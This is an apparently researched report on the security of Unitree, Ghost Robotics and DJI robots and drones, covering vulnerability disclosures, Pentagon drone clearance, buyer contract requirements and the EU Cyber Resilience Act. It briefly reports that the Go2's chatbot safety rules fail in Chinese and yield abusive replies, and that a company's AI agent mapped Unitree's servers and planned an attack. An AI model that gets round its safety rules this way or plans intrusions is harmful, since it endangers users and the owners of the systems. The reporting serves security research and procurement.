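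The versions also differ on the G1's encryption, which protects the robot's settings files with two layers. In the long version, the inner layer withstood more than 500 attempts to undo it, and Mayoral-Vilches praises Unitree for this. Help Net Security, reporting the company's analysis, describes the same layer as weak enough to break by trying every possibility.

Both versions praise Unitree's security overall. The short one calls it the most mature its authors have seen in commercial robotics, and the long one grades it B+ in one chapter and B in another. Some of the praise is hard to reconcile with the findings. In a table, the long version credits the G1 with having no secrets built into its software, but the team had found a key identical in every G1, and finding it took less than 0.02 seconds.

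Alias Robotics sells robot security and develops AI agents that search for weaknesses and defend against attacks. Its team installed one on the G1 and had it map Unitree's servers and plan an attack, which it did not carry out. The paper concludes that organizations with humanoid robots need defensive AI of this kind. The company's commercial interest is a good reason to doubt the paper's more dramatic conclusions, which go beyond the recorded messages and would help sell its products. The messages themselves are not in doubt for that reason, since another laboratory with a G1 could check them.

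CIIRC is more cautious. It finds that direct public evidence about the G1 is limited and comes mainly from these two papers, and that nobody has repeated the work at scale across firmware versions. Both papers come from the same company and report the same findings, so they count as roughly one source.

Other accounts are less careful. Help Net Security reported that captured samples show the robot sending audio and video, and Sabouri, in a survey of others' research, also says the G1 sends recorded audio to distant servers. Accounts that repeat the claim are probably all describing the same robot.

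CIIRC still advises owners to treat a G1 as untrusted and keep it on a separate network without direct internet access. Mayoral-Vilches also recommends an isolated network and switching off Bluetooth. But he told IEEE Spectrum, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real", and CIIRC notes that unauthorized changes void Unitree's warranty.

### Ten weaknesses in the Go2

The Go2 matters more to police forces than the humanoid does. In December 2025, Huang, Li and colleagues at Shandong University and City University of Hong Kong published *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, a broader audit of the Go2. They tested the robot's wireless links, phone app, cloud accounts and hardware ports, and found ten weaknesses in three layers of the system.

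| Layer | Weakness | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and control | Same encryption key in every robot | Outsiders can read and forge set-up messages |
| Sensors and control | Predictable greeting between phone and robot | A stranger's device can pose as the owner's phone |
| Sensors and control | Poorly protected Wi-Fi password | An attacker can join the owner's network |
| Sensors and control | No check that the app has reached the real server | An attacker on the network can read and alter traffic |
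| Sensors and control | Weak default administrator password | Others on the network can take full control |
| Core components | Chatbot safety rules that fail in Chinese | The robot gives abusive or unsafe replies |
| Core components | Phone app that relays other apps' commands | A malicious app can move the robot |
| Core components | Weak proof of ownership | A stranger can register an unclaimed robot |
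| Core components | Weak check before removing an owner | A stranger can cut off the real owner |
| External ports | Unprotected firmware | Someone holding the robot can copy or replace its software |

Huang and colleagues call all ten flaws previously undocumented, but the first two in the table overlap with the Bluetooth research, and Makris had published the shared key in July. The overlap is useful confirmation because researchers at a Chinese university, with no obvious stake in American arguments about Chinese robots, found the same basic mistake. The default password repeats a mistake from the Go1.

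The ownership weaknesses may be the worst for a police force. An attacker who has been near an unclaimed or newly reset robot could register it later from anywhere, and one who can remove the current owner doesn't have to wait for a reset. The chatbot is the least worrying, since the tests produced insults and role-play but no dangerous movement. One benefit of the unprotected firmware is that owners and independent researchers can inspect software that they couldn't read on a better-protected robot.

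The paper gives no firmware version, so it is unclear whether the tested robot had received any fixes since September. It also does not mention telling Unitree about the findings. The team was looking for ways outsiders could get in, so the Go2 may send telemetry as the G1 does even though the list does not include it.

### Unitree's response to the reports

The researchers had emailed Unitree about the Go1 only after publishing their full findings. This time they contacted the company on May 14, 2025, four months before publication. According to AHA!'s timeline, Unitree said on July 20 that a fix might take years. The company stopped replying that month. Makris posted the shared key on X in July, which was questionable because it helped potential attackers while owners had no fix.

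Unitree replied publicly on September 29, nine days after the full disclosure. In a LinkedIn statement quoted by IEEE Spectrum, the company said it had "completed the majority of the fixes" and would release them soon. On October 7, AHA! confirmed that recent updates did not address the Bluetooth flaw. This does not quite contradict Unitree, which had given no release date. But the statement is hard to reconcile with the July estimate that repairs would take years, unless the "majority" left out the hardest repair. In the quoted passage, Unitree also did not name any flaws or firmware versions, so customers could not use it to check whether their own robots were safe.

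*From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes how Laflamme and another researcher bought a Go2 together and spent seven days attacking it. In February 2026, they published two more ways to take full control of the robot. One required no login from an attacker on the same network, and the other involved tampering with data stored in the phone app. The entry for *CVE-2026-27509* (NVD, 2026) in the US government's vulnerability database lists affected firmware newer than any Go2 version AHA! had tested the previous autumn.

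The poor protection of Unitree's firmware updates also became public that February. According to INCIBE's record of CVE-2026-1442, a robot could accept an altered update as genuine, which a signature check by the robot should prevent. Nobody had publicly shown how to get an altered update into the update process.

In May 2026 the YouTuber Benn Jordan publicly demonstrated another takeover of a Unitree robot. Posch (2026), in *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs*, reports that Jordan could run commands on the quadruped through its Wi-Fi password field. Posch links this to the CVE number of the Go1 tunnel, but the flaw sounds much more like the Bluetooth set-up flaw. If it was the same flaw, either Unitree had not fixed it or Jordan's robot did not have the fix.

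Jordan also found that the robot sent traffic to Chinese servers when its software determined that nobody was watching. Posch calls this traffic highly suspicious. Timing transmissions to avoid observers would be stronger evidence of concealment than anything in the G1 study. Posch does not describe what the traffic contained or how the software determined that nobody was watching, and many devices upload data when idle to avoid slowing down other work.

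In August 2026, Laflamme disclosed two more ways to take over a Unitree robot, this time the G1 EDU, the version for researchers and developers. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) describes one that starts over Bluetooth and needs neither pairing nor a password. It again involves the Wi-Fi set-up, and it affects firmware up to version 1.5.2, whereas AHA! had tested the G1 only up to 1.4.4. The other works from the same local network as the robot and has a severity score of 8.7, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026). A Go2 flaw followed in October, which OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) lists as critical, with a score of 9.4 and no known exploitation.

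The August flaws differ in detail from the September 2025 flaw, so Unitree may well have repaired the original code. If so, the repair was narrow, because almost a year later an attacker could still take over a G1 EDU through the same set-up function. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not verify any firmware release that fixed either August flaw.

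Unitree acted on part of Laflamme's work before he published it. In July 2026 it corrected a check in its cloud service that had let one owner reach another owner's G1. It had also cancelled the Go1 tunnel key within days. Both repairs were on servers, where one change protects every customer at once. Firmware repairs seem to be much slower, and a shared key is especially hard to replace because older phone apps and robots would no longer recognize each other. This might explain the July 2025 estimate that a fix would take years, but it does not excuse the later silence.

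### Carelessness or design

Makris asked in IEEE Spectrum whether Unitree was adding such vulnerabilities on purpose or through sloppy development, and said that "both answers are equally bad". The answer is probably different for the Bluetooth flaw and the G1's telemetry.

Carelessness is a better explanation for the Bluetooth flaw than intent. Unitree already controls the robots' updates, so it has little need for a hole that works only at close range. Anyone within range could also exploit the flaw, including criminals and foreign intelligence services, and it exposed Unitree's customers in China as well as those abroad. The best argument for intent is that a deliberate flaw would be easy to deny if it looked like a mistake. But the G1 also ran an edition of ROS 2, a common set of robot software, whose support had ended in May 2023. That has no obvious value to a spy and might easily happen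 when a company is rushing to ship.

Other manufacturers have made similar mistakes. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) reports that Hypershell, which makes powered exoskeletons, left administrator passwords for its Chinese and international databases in its app files. It also reports that HOBOT, which makes window-cleaning robots, did not limit the creation of anonymous accounts. These examples make carelessness at Unitree more plausible, but they don't show that it was unavoidable. Sabouri notes that security varies greatly among quadruped makers and that many people treat Boston Dynamics' Spot as the benchmark.

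The G1's telemetry, by contrast, was certainly deliberate. Somebody at Unitree chose the contents of the reports, the five-minute interval and the automatic reconnection. It is unclear why the company wanted the data. An engineer would collect battery and motor readings to predict breakdowns, but they would be a poor choice for spying on conversations.

The reports are hard to turn off because a supervising program restarts any telemetry program that an owner stops, and the robot encrypts the relevant settings. Mayoral-Vilches sees a worse motive in this. But the supervising program also restarts the software that controls the robot's movement, a function any walking robot needs, and companies often encrypt settings to protect their designs from competitors. Unitree's failure to tell owners about the reports is harder to defend, since it could easily have added a notice and an off switch.

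A police force's options depend on whether the flaws are accidental or deliberate. Unitree can fix careless code if it chooses to, but a force that suspects the company of spying cannot rely on its updates and would have to isolate the robot or buy from another supplier. Changing suppliers does not guarantee better security, as researchers found when they examined the American-made Vision 60.

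## Approved suppliers: the Vision 60 robot and the Pentagon's cleared drones

Ghost Robotics of Philadelphia builds the Vision 60 for soldiers and guards. Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida began patrolling with it in 2021, and later that year the company displayed one with a rifle on its back. Sabouri writes that American and allied forces use the robot extensively for perimeter security and reconnaissance. An army that wanted a four-legged robot from a non-Chinese company would naturally consider it.

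The Vision 60 and Unitree's robots are distantly related, however. Gavin Kenneally, a co-founder of Ghost Robotics, earlier worked on a US Army-funded walking robot project at the University of Pennsylvania. He told Martina that the project turned into "basically, the first Unitree robot that had any kind of scale".

Ghost Robotics also has a foreign owner, though from an allied country. Ghost Robotics (2024) announced that the South Korean arms maker LIG Nex1 had bought a controlling 60 percent stake for $240 million. Houlihan Lokey, the bank that advised the seller, says the sale closed on July 26, 2024, and names a Korean private equity firm as co-buyer. The US government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks approved the sale, according to Daum's *LIG Nex1 acquires 60% stake in Ghost Robotics* (2024). Hyundai controls Boston Dynamics, so the two best-known American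 makers of four-legged robots both have South Korean parent companies.

### The flaws in the Vision 60

Fifteen months after the sale, Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, disclosed three flaws in the robot. *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) rates the worst as critical, with a severity score of 9.2 out of 10. The robot did not check who was sending it commands, and the commands were not encrypted, so a stranger could pose as the operator's tablet and take full control over Wi-Fi or a mobile network.

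The other two flaws are rated high. The robot's external ports accept any device plugged into them, which exposes its internal network (8.7). The control app contains login details for the robot, and an attacker who recovers them can also take it over (7.0).

Three more high-severity flaws followed in July 2026, this time in a version of the control app. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) gives two of them a severity score of 8.7 and the third 7.7. Anybody on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its control page without logging in, watch the cameras, steer the robot and trigger the emergency stop. An intruder with a modified app could watch the video during a mission without the operator noticing. An intruder could also disconnect the operator and block them from reconnecting.

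None of these flaws is a backdoor, and INCIBE describes no undisclosed connection to Ghost Robotics or LIG Nex1. Most of the attacks require someone to be near the robot or already on its network. That requirement gives less protection to a robot guarding a fence, because the intruders it is there to catch will be near it.

The 9.2 is not directly comparable with the 6.6 for the Go1's tunnel, because INCIBE used a newer version of CVSS. The main difference between the flaws is that an attacker needed a key to reach the Go1 but not to command the Vision 60.

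INCIBE lists no known exploitation of any of the six flaws. A base that runs the robot over its own encrypted radio network, as some military users may, would also be better protected than the scores indicate. But according to both advisories, nobody had reported a solution, and neither includes a reply from Ghost Robotics. A military supplier may well send fixes to its customers privately. If so, a police department considering a Vision 60 has no public way to find out whether its robot will be safe.

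### Six quadrupeds compared

Sabouri's survey, published in February 2026, scores six makes of quadruped from 0 to 10 on encryption, login checks, firmware security, history of vulnerabilities and trust in the supply chain. The overall score is the plain average of the five. The table also gives an average without the supply chain score, the category closest to a judgment about where a robot comes from.

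| Robot | Maker's home country | Overall score | Without supply chain | Sabouri's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Dynamics Spot | United States | 8.8 | 9.0 | High |
| ANYbotics ANYmal | Switzerland | 7.2 | 7.3 | Low |
| Xiaomi CyberDog | China | 3.8 | 4.0 | Medium |
| Unitree Go1, Go2 and G1 | China | 2.2 | 2.3 | High |
| Ghost Robotics Vision 60 | United States | 2.2 | 1.5 | High or medium |
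| Deep Robotics X30 | China | No score | No score | Low |

The Vision 60 ties with Unitree only because Sabouri gives it 5 for its supply chain and Unitree 2. It comes last on the four technical categories. Spot and the Vision 60 are both American robots with South Korean owners, but they are at opposite ends of the table. Origin is still some guide, since a buyer who avoided Chinese robots would have avoided two poor scores, but that would not have ruled out the Vision 60.

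The scores are rough because Sabouri did not test any of the robots and worked from makers' documents, published flaws and other people's analyses. Spot earns its marks for encrypted links, signed firmware and a different key in every robot, all described in Boston Dynamics' own documentation. ANYmal scores 7 or 8 in every category, although Sabouri found no independent audit and no public details of its encryption or logins. Under the survey's own scoring rules, limited documentation should earn a 5 or 6. A robot may also have no published flaws because nobody has looked hard for them.

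The survey also has some internal errors. One table lists no public flaws for Spot while another lists some, and two tables give different confidence levels for the Vision 60's score. Sabouri recalculates the scores with login checks and firmware security counting double, and reports 1.4 for the Vision 60 and 2.0 for Unitree. Applying that weighting to the survey's own category scores gives 2.0 and 2.3, about half the reported gap. The broad finding still holds, because INCIBE's advisories independently show how weak the Vision 60's protection was.

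CyberScoop's *U.S. robotics companies want federal help to keep Chinese robots out* reports that at a 2026 House hearing, executives unanimously urged Congress to stop federal agencies from buying Chinese robots. Matthew Malchano of Boston Dynamics cited Unitree's wireless flaw. He and an executive from Scale AI also asked for a government security review of foreign-made robots. Boston Dynamics would gain from a purchasing ban, though it also has a good security record. A review limited to foreign-made robots would have missed the American-made Vision 60.

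### How a drone gets onto the Blue UAS list

Drone buyers have a better guide than nationality in the Blue UAS list, the Pentagon's list of small drones and parts cleared for military purchase (UAS stands for uncrewed aircraft system). The list dates from 2020, after Congress barred the Pentagon from buying Chinese drones or drones with certain Chinese parts. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, ran the list until December 2025. The Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA) runs it now.

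*DCMA accelerates Blue List process* (Kaneshiro, 2026) describes the usual route onto the Blue List. The drone's maker submits a completed checklist through a website, then hires a "Recognized Assessor", a private organization that the Pentagon has approved to examine drones. The assessor evaluates the company and the product and files a report, which DCMA uses to decide whether to list the drone.

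The examination covers the origin of a drone's components and its cybersecurity, according to Autonomy Global's *DIU Blue UAS Recognized Assessors*. The law covers components such as the flight controller, radio, camera and operating software, but not motors or batteries, so a listed drone can still have Chinese ones. DroneXL's *Blue UAS Cleared List* (2026) says assessors verify software and firmware as well as hardware, but Kaneshiro mentions only compliance with the defense act that contains the component rules. Neither account makes clear how hard assessors try to break into a drone.

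*DCMA champions 'Drone Dominance' objectives* (Perry, 2025) describes a faster route for a drone that a military unit wants. The unit sponsors the drone and delivers one for inspection, and inspectors check every component against the list. If all the components are already on it, the drone qualifies, and if one is missing, only that component goes to an assessor. A full assessment costs more than $80,000, while examining a single component costs $5,000 to $20,000.

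Titan Dynamics, a maker of 3D-printed drones, tried this route in a 2025 pilot. A few of its parts failed, so the company redesigned the drone and resubmitted it the same day. The drone was listed 10 days after the first email. Kaneshiro (2026), in *DCMA conducts interagency Small Unmanned Aerial Systems, Blue List training*, quotes a DCMA official as saying that listing used to take months and can now take only days.

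Checking parts is a sensible way to enforce a rule about where they come from, but a drone's security also depends on how its parts work together. The Vision 60's unprotected command link was a design flaw that replacing a component with an approved one would not have fixed. A review that saves time by examining only the unfamiliar parts could easily miss a similar flaw in a drone.

In 2025 the Pentagon also began allowing generals, admirals and senior civilian officials to certify drones, parts and software from a checklist, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *DIU Outlines Immediate Updates to Blue UAS Lists*. DroneLife (2025) reports that makers pay for their own assessments, which gives assessors some reason to keep them happy. One assessor is AUVSI, the drone industry's trade association. DroneLife adds that any drone with AUVSI's "Green UAS" certificate goes onto the Blue list automatically.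 None of this shows that an assessor has passed an unsafe drone, but it gives the industry unusual power to approve its own products.

A unit may still need permission to fly a drone that is on the list. The Pentagon now divides the list into a broad Cleared list and a smaller Select list. Drones on the Select list have won a competition or have a military sponsor, and they have an authority to operate, which is formal permission for military use. DroneXL says every cleared drone has this permission, but UAS Vision's *DIU Announces Two-Tiered System for Blue UAS* says the armed services can use the outside assessments to help decide whether to grant it.

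The list had five drones in 2020 and more than 50 by early 2026, from over 30 makers, by DroneXL's count. DIU counted 81 companies it had put on the list by the handover. That total probably includes parts makers and companies that are no longer on the list.

### Updates and removals

Clearance applies to one configuration of a drone. DroneXL warns that if a buyer loads different firmware, swaps the payload or adds another company's radio, the listing no longer covers the drone until somebody reassesses the change. This is the most valuable part of the system for controlling updates, because it requires an outside check of the maker's new software before it reaches the drone.

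It also slows repairs. If a maker discovers a serious flaw, its customers must either wait for approval of the fix or fly an uncleared version. DIU recognized the problem early. *DIU updates Blue UAS program, adding new systems* (DiNardo, 2024) reports that DIU shortened approvals by monitoring the software continuously instead of starting each review afresh. The US communications regulator, the FCC, had a similar problem with its import ban. The ban's rules would have blocked security updates to drones already in use, but the FCC waived those rules.

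A drone can come off the list without anyone finding fault with it. In one week around the start of March 2025, eight companies were removed and three were added, which cut the total from 15 to 10. DroneXL attributes the change to a routine refresh. Wingtra, one of the companies removed, said in its notice *March 2025* that DIU had narrowed its focus to drones for combat units. Another removed drone, the Spirit from Ascent AeroSystems, had returned by September and was on both the Cleared and Select lists.

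When the Pentagon removes a drone from the list like this, it creates a supply problem for fire departments. Many federal and state grants require or favor Blue UAS drones, so a department can lose funding for a model that still works just as well. Removal matters more now because the FCC exempts listed drones from the import ban until January 1, 2028.

### American military systems that proved insecure

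The Blue list covers aircraft, so the Vision 60 never had to qualify for it. The American drone and control systems publicly reported as insecure are not on the list either, but they are a reason not to treat domestic manufacture as proof of security.

The best-known case involves the Predator, a large armed drone built in California. In December 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq had recorded live video from Predators with software costing about $26. The drones sent the video without encryption, a weakness American officials had known about since the 1990s. The militants could watch the video but could not steer the drones. Still, an enemy used this flaw in a war, and no one has shown that this has happened with the Unitree tunnel.

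In September 2025 the US Army's chief technology officer warned in a memo that a prototype battlefield network for commanders, built by Anduril, Palantir and other American companies, was "very high risk", and that the Army could not control which users saw what or verify that the software was secure. Anduril replied that the memo described an outdated version, and the Army said it had dealt with the problems. This was a fairly good outcome for a prototype, but it depended on the Army having enough access to the software to find the faults, which few buyers of a commercial robot have.

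### What a buyer can require

Governments could judge a robot on how it works as well as, or instead of, where it comes from. Sabouri notes that cars and industrial robots have established security standards, while walking robots have no security certificate of their own. Until one exists, a buyer has to put security requirements in the purchase contract. The most useful requirements have quite different effects on access, update control and supply.

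| Requirement | Access | Update control | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logins and encryption on every route | Keeps strangers out, but not a maker that holds the keys | No effect | No effect |
| Software inventory | Can reveal an undisclosed remote-access program | Shows what an update added or removed | Shows which other companies the robot relies on |
| Signed updates that the buyer can delay | Keeps out software that a stranger has altered | Buyer chooses when, maker chooses what | Lets the buyer refuse an update that removes a feature |
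| Operation without the maker's servers | Removes the reason for a permanent connection | Buyer can load updates by hand | Robot still works if the maker ends its online services |
| Isolated network | Blocks distant access, but not an attacker beside the robot | Stops updates from arriving unannounced | No effect |

A software inventory, or software bill of materials, lists the programs and code libraries in a product. A complete one for the Go1 would have included the CloudSail program, and a buyer could have asked what it was for. An inventory of the Vision 60 would have helped much less, because its worst flaw was a missing check, which an inventory wouldn't show. Buyers also have to rely on the maker's honesty unless someone compares the inventory with the firmware.

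The right to delay an update lets a police force test it on one robot before installing it on the rest, but waiting also delays any security fixes. A stricter contract could require both the maker and the buyer to sign new firmware before a robot accepts it. This would give the buyer a veto, but probably only a large army or a national police agency would have the staff to use it well.

Isolation is the cheapest measure and probably the best single defense against a maker the buyer distrusts. It would have cut off both the Go1's tunnel and the G1's status reports, but it would have done little against the flaws in the Vision 60, most of which an attacker could exploit through the robot's own Wi-Fi or ports. Logins and encryption help against that kind of attacker but do little against the maker, so a buyer needs them as well as isolation.

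Most of this technology is ready. Sabouri rates encryption, logins and network isolation as proven in ordinary use, and signed firmware nearly as highly, with Spot as the working example. Encryption typically adds 1 to 3 milliseconds to each message, which a walking robot can tolerate. Setting up a new encrypted connection takes 100 to 150 milliseconds, which is riskier because a 50-millisecond delay can make a robot miss a step on the stairs. Engineers can avoid most of the setup delay by letting the robot resume an earlier connection.

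The obstacle is more often the work of setting up security. ROS 2, the software the Vision 60 runs on, has built-in security functions, but someone has to issue a digital certificate to each part of the system and write rules for what each part may do. Many teams leave the functions off. INCIBE found them off on the Vision 60, which by default had no login checks on its internal messages. Sabouri thinks the most effective improvement most owners could make is to switch on the protection their robots already have.

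A ban based on country of origin only changes which company a buyer depends on for parts and support. To reduce that dependence, the buyer has to stock parts, find a second source for them, or have the maker deposit its designs and source code with a third party that will release them if the maker stops support.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union has made several of these requirements law. Its Cyber Resilience Act entered into force on December 10, 2024, and covers most products with software that can connect to another device or a network, wherever the maker is based. Since September 11, 2026, makers have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are exploiting. They must send the authorities a warning within 24 hours of learning about the flaw, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

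The main duties start on December 11, 2027. From then on, a maker may not put a product on the EU market with a known exploitable vulnerability. It must protect the product against unauthorized access, choose secure default settings and collect no more data than the product needs. It must also keep a software inventory and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. If a product installs security updates automatically, the user must be able to postpone them or opt out. The largest fines are €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

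These rules would have affected most of the robots described so far. Unitree could not lawfully put a Go2 on the European market in 2028 with a Bluetooth flaw it knew about and had not fixed, and it would have trouble justifying status reports that owners cannot switch off. The rules would also apply to the Vision 60 unless Ghost Robotics could use the exemption for products developed exclusively for defense or national security, which may be difficult because the company also sells the robot to industry. The reporting duty that began in September 2026 is narrower and would not have covered the Vision 60's flaws, because nobody has shown that an attacker exploited them.

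The Act protects owners from strangers much better than from the maker. A company may keep a remote-access channel if it secures the channel properly, and it still writes every update. It must show its software inventory to the authorities on request, but need not give customers a copy. The Act does not require it to sell spare parts. Makers of most products may also assess their own compliance, so a police force that wants an independent examination will usually have to pay for one, and for another when the firmware changes.

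## DJI drones in American government service

In 2017 the US Army ordered its soldiers to stop flying DJI drones, then the off-the-shelf drones it used most. American agencies have since tested DJI's products, cleared some for limited use, warned against the rest and barred new models from the country. None of these agencies has published evidence that DJI spied on a customer through a drone. Officials have often cited classified information, and DJI is now asking the courts to overturn two decisions based partly on such information.

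### The first bans

On August 2, 2017, Lieutenant General Joseph Anderson, the Army's head of plans and operations, ordered units to stop all use of DJI products, delete the company's apps and remove the batteries and memory cards from the drones. The Army had already issued more than 300 flight-safety approvals for DJI equipment, so the order affected many units. His stated reason was "increased awareness of cyber vulnerabilities." The order cited two studies from that May, a classified one by the Army Research Laboratory and a Navy memo on operational risks, but did not describe any vulnerabilities. DJI complained that the Army had not consulted it.

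A week later, a Los Angeles intelligence office of the immigration agency ICE assessed with "moderate confidence" that DJI was giving the Chinese government data about American infrastructure and police. In intelligence work, "moderate confidence" means plausible but not well corroborated. The office relied heavily on an unnamed source in the drone industry. DJI called the claims false.

The best public evidence against DJI that year came from Kevin Finisterre, later one of the two researchers who exposed the Unitree Go1's tunnel. DJI's developers had left secret keys in code that anyone could read online. Finisterre could use them to reach customers' flight logs, passports and driver's licenses in DJI's cloud storage. Some of the logs belonged to accounts with military and government addresses. This confirmed that DJI held flight data from government users and had protected it carelessly,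 though nothing about it suggests spying.

The Interior Department, which runs the national parks and much other federal land, was more trusting at first. Its aviation office tested two "Government Edition" models, which DJI had modified to keep data from leaving the drone and its controller. In July 2019 the office reported that they worked as promised and recommended them for missions without sensitive data. On October 30, Secretary David Bernhardt nevertheless grounded all the department's drones that were made in China or had Chinese parts, nearly its whole fleet of about 800. A formal order followed on January 29, 2020, with exceptions for emergencies such as wildfires and searches for missing people. Bernhardt wanted to support American drone production as well as improve cybersecurity, so grounding the drones did not require the department to reject its own test results.

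### The phone app and the Pentagon's two answers

In July 2020 the French security company Synacktiv published an analysis of DJI GO 4, the Android app that many owners used to fly their drones. The app could download an update from DJI's server and prompt the pilot to install it, bypassing Google's app store. Google checks the apps in its store and forbids them to update themselves this way. DJI could therefore have put unreviewed software on a pilot's phone, where the app already had permission to use the camera, microphone and location. Synacktiv also found that the app could keep running after the pilot closed it, and that earlier versions had collected identifying numbers from the phone and its SIM card. GRIMM, an American security company, repeated the work and confirmed the main findings.

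Neither company reported that DJI had abused the update function. DJI said it used the function to replace altered copies of the app, which some pilots installed to get around altitude limits and no-fly zones, and that its government customers used different software. That purpose is believable, but the function is still a clear case of update control, because it could also replace a genuine app with other software.

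In May 2021, an analyst with the Army's special operations command found no malicious code in two DJI Government Edition drones and recommended them for government use. The Hill, a Washington newspaper, reported this on June 1. On July 23 the Pentagon called the report "inaccurate and uncoordinated", said nobody had authorized its release and repeated that DJI's systems posed potential threats to national security. It did not identify a mistake in the analysis. The analyst and the Pentagon could both be right, because the analyst had examined only the code in two products, while the Pentagon was stating a policy about the company.

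In January 2024 the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued guidance on Chinese-made drones for companies and local governments that run essential services. They warned that Chinese law could give the state access to company data, and that updates could add functions without the owner's knowledge. They recommended buying American drones designed with security in mind, and advised organizations that kept Chinese drones to isolate them from their main networks and check updates before installing them. The advice was sensible, but the agencies published no new drone tests with it. Critics of DJI still later treated the warning as evidence. FDD (2026), a filing by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, cites press coverage of the warning in urging regulators to keep DJI out.

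### The audits compared

DJI answers such warnings by citing outside tests, including the Interior Department's evaluation, a Homeland Security test by Idaho National Laboratory, and a study by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton for PrecisionHawk, an American drone company. An earlier report came from Kivu, a San Francisco firm that DJI hired after the accusations of 2017. University researchers have also tested the drones. *Security Vulnerabilities Detected in Drones Made by DJI*, from CASA, a research center in Bochum, Germany, describes how a team fed large numbers of random inputs to the hardware and firmware and watched for crashes or unwanted changes. The table also includes the 2026 study by the American security company OnDefend.

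| Study | Who paid | Products | What the testers examined | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kivu, 2018 | DJI | Spark, Mavic, Phantom 4 and Inspire 2, with the GO 4 app | Data stored and sent by drones and app | Photos, video and flight logs went to DJI only if the user chose to share them |
| Interior Department, 2019 | Interior Department | Government Edition Mavic Pro and Matrice 600 Pro | Test flights and data traffic | No data left the drone and controller |
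| Idaho National Laboratory, 2019 | Department of Homeland Security | The same two Government Edition models | Possible data leaks | No major concern about leaks |
| Booz Allen Hamilton, 2020 | PrecisionHawk | The same two models and a Mavic 2 Enterprise | Data traffic and security flaws | No evidence of data going to DJI or China |
| Synacktiv and GRIMM, 2020 | An unnamed defense and public safety supplier paid GRIMM | GO 4 app for Android | The app's code and behavior | Updates from outside the app store, excessive data collection |
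| CASA, 2023 | Academic research | Mini 2, Air 2, Mavic 2 and Mavic 3 | Hardware and firmware | 16 flaws, which DJI fixed |
| OnDefend, 2026 | DJI | Air 3S and Matrice 4E, with controllers and apps | Software, firmware, circuit boards and radio signals | 10 low-risk findings, none more serious |

Tests that DJI or its customers paid for tend to favor DJI more than other tests do. The funding may have influenced the results, but the studies also examined different things. Three of the reassuring results concern Government Edition drones, which DJI designed to stay off the internet, while Synacktiv analyzed GO 4, a consumer app that used the internet constantly. A clean result for the Government Edition therefore does not contradict a poor one for GO 4, and it has little bearing on a police department that buys an ordinary DJI drone.

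The German study is especially useful because nobody in the American dispute paid for it. Some of the flaws it found could have let an attacker crash a drone in flight, so Kivu's finding about data sharing, even if entirely correct, did not show that the drones were secure overall. The researchers told DJI about the flaws before publishing, and DJI fixed them, which is a better record than Unitree's with the Bluetooth flaw.

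### The 2026 OnDefend study

OnDefend tested two current DJI drones between October 2025 and March 2026. The Air 3S, a camera drone, costs roughly $1,100 to $1,600 according to Security Point Break (2026), and the Matrice 4E, a surveying and inspection model, costs about $5,000. DJI authorized and paid for the work. But Tom's Hardware's *Independent cyber audit finds zero malware or backdoors in DJI drones* reports that OnDefend bought the Air 3S through a retailer and the Matrice from a dealer's stock, without DJI choosing either. This made it hard for DJI to supply specially cleaned-up drones.

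The team attacked the drones, their controllers and their flight apps. It tried to intercept traffic between the parts of the system, took the machines apart to inspect the circuit boards, and measured radio signals from 1 megahertz to 6 gigahertz. That range includes satellite navigation, most mobile phone signals and the main Wi-Fi bands. The radio measurements would not have detected a hidden transmitter operating above 6 gigahertz, though the circuit board inspection might have.

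OnDefend's *DJI Drone Security Evaluation* (2026) lists 10 low-risk findings and 13 observations, with no medium-risk, high-risk or critical findings. The low-risk findings included outdated encryption settings in an app and login codes placed inside web addresses, where a server's logs might record them. Many phone apps have problems like these. OnDefend reported finding no evidence of hidden backdoors, no data sent outside the United States, and no workable way to hijack the drones or turn them into weapons.

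A passage from the assessment in DJI's press release refers to "no clear evidence" of backdoors, which is slightly more guarded than the summary's "no evidence". The difference could mean that the testers found something ambiguous they could not resolve, though it may just be careful drafting. The finding about data leaving the country is also narrower than it sounds, because if DJI runs a server in the United States, its engineers in Shenzhen may be able to log in to it.

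Even so, this is the strongest public evidence in DJI's favor. The team spent five months examining the hardware and software of ordinary products. OnDefend's reputation also depends on finding hidden channels, since TikTok's American data security division appointed it as one of its inspectors in 2024. But PetaPixel's *Independent Audit Finds No Security Basis for Restricting DJI in the USA* (2026) overstates the conclusion. A test of two drones cannot settle whether the United States should import everything DJI makes, because some objections concern Chinese law and dependence on one supplier.

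### Why an audit does not cover the next update

If testers find a backdoor in a version of DJI's firmware, that finding remains true of that version whatever DJI does later, but finding none shows only that their methods did not reveal one in the versions they examined. DJI acknowledges this limit in its announcement, and OnDefend recommends testing each new update. According to sUAS News' *Inside the DJI Trust Center* (2026), a penetration tester's critical reading of DJI's published audits, OnDefend's general guide to its attack simulations also includes a disclaimer about these simulations.

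DJI is fixing the ten low-risk findings through firmware updates, so a police department has much the same choice as the owner of a cleared drone. It can keep the flawed software that OnDefend tested or install fixes that OnDefend has not tested. Installing the fixes is normally better, but the audit then no longer fully covers the department's drones.

Buying test drones anonymously does not rule out a targeted update. DJI can identify each drone by its serial number, so it could send one update to most customers and a different one to a chosen customer. Nobody has shown DJI doing this, and OnDefend could not test updates that did not yet exist. A buyer could guard against this by comparing its update file with other customers' files, or by accepting only files that an outside laboratory has approved, as the Pentagon does for its cleared drones.

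Auditing every release would be slow. DJI planned 25 new products for the American market in 2026, including some that are not drones. At OnDefend's pace of two products in five months, one team would need more than five years to test them all once. The actual time would be shorter because many products share software, and comparing a new version with an approved one is quicker than starting again. Someone would still have to fund the audits permanently, and DJI would have to give the testers enough access to each update to audit it properly.

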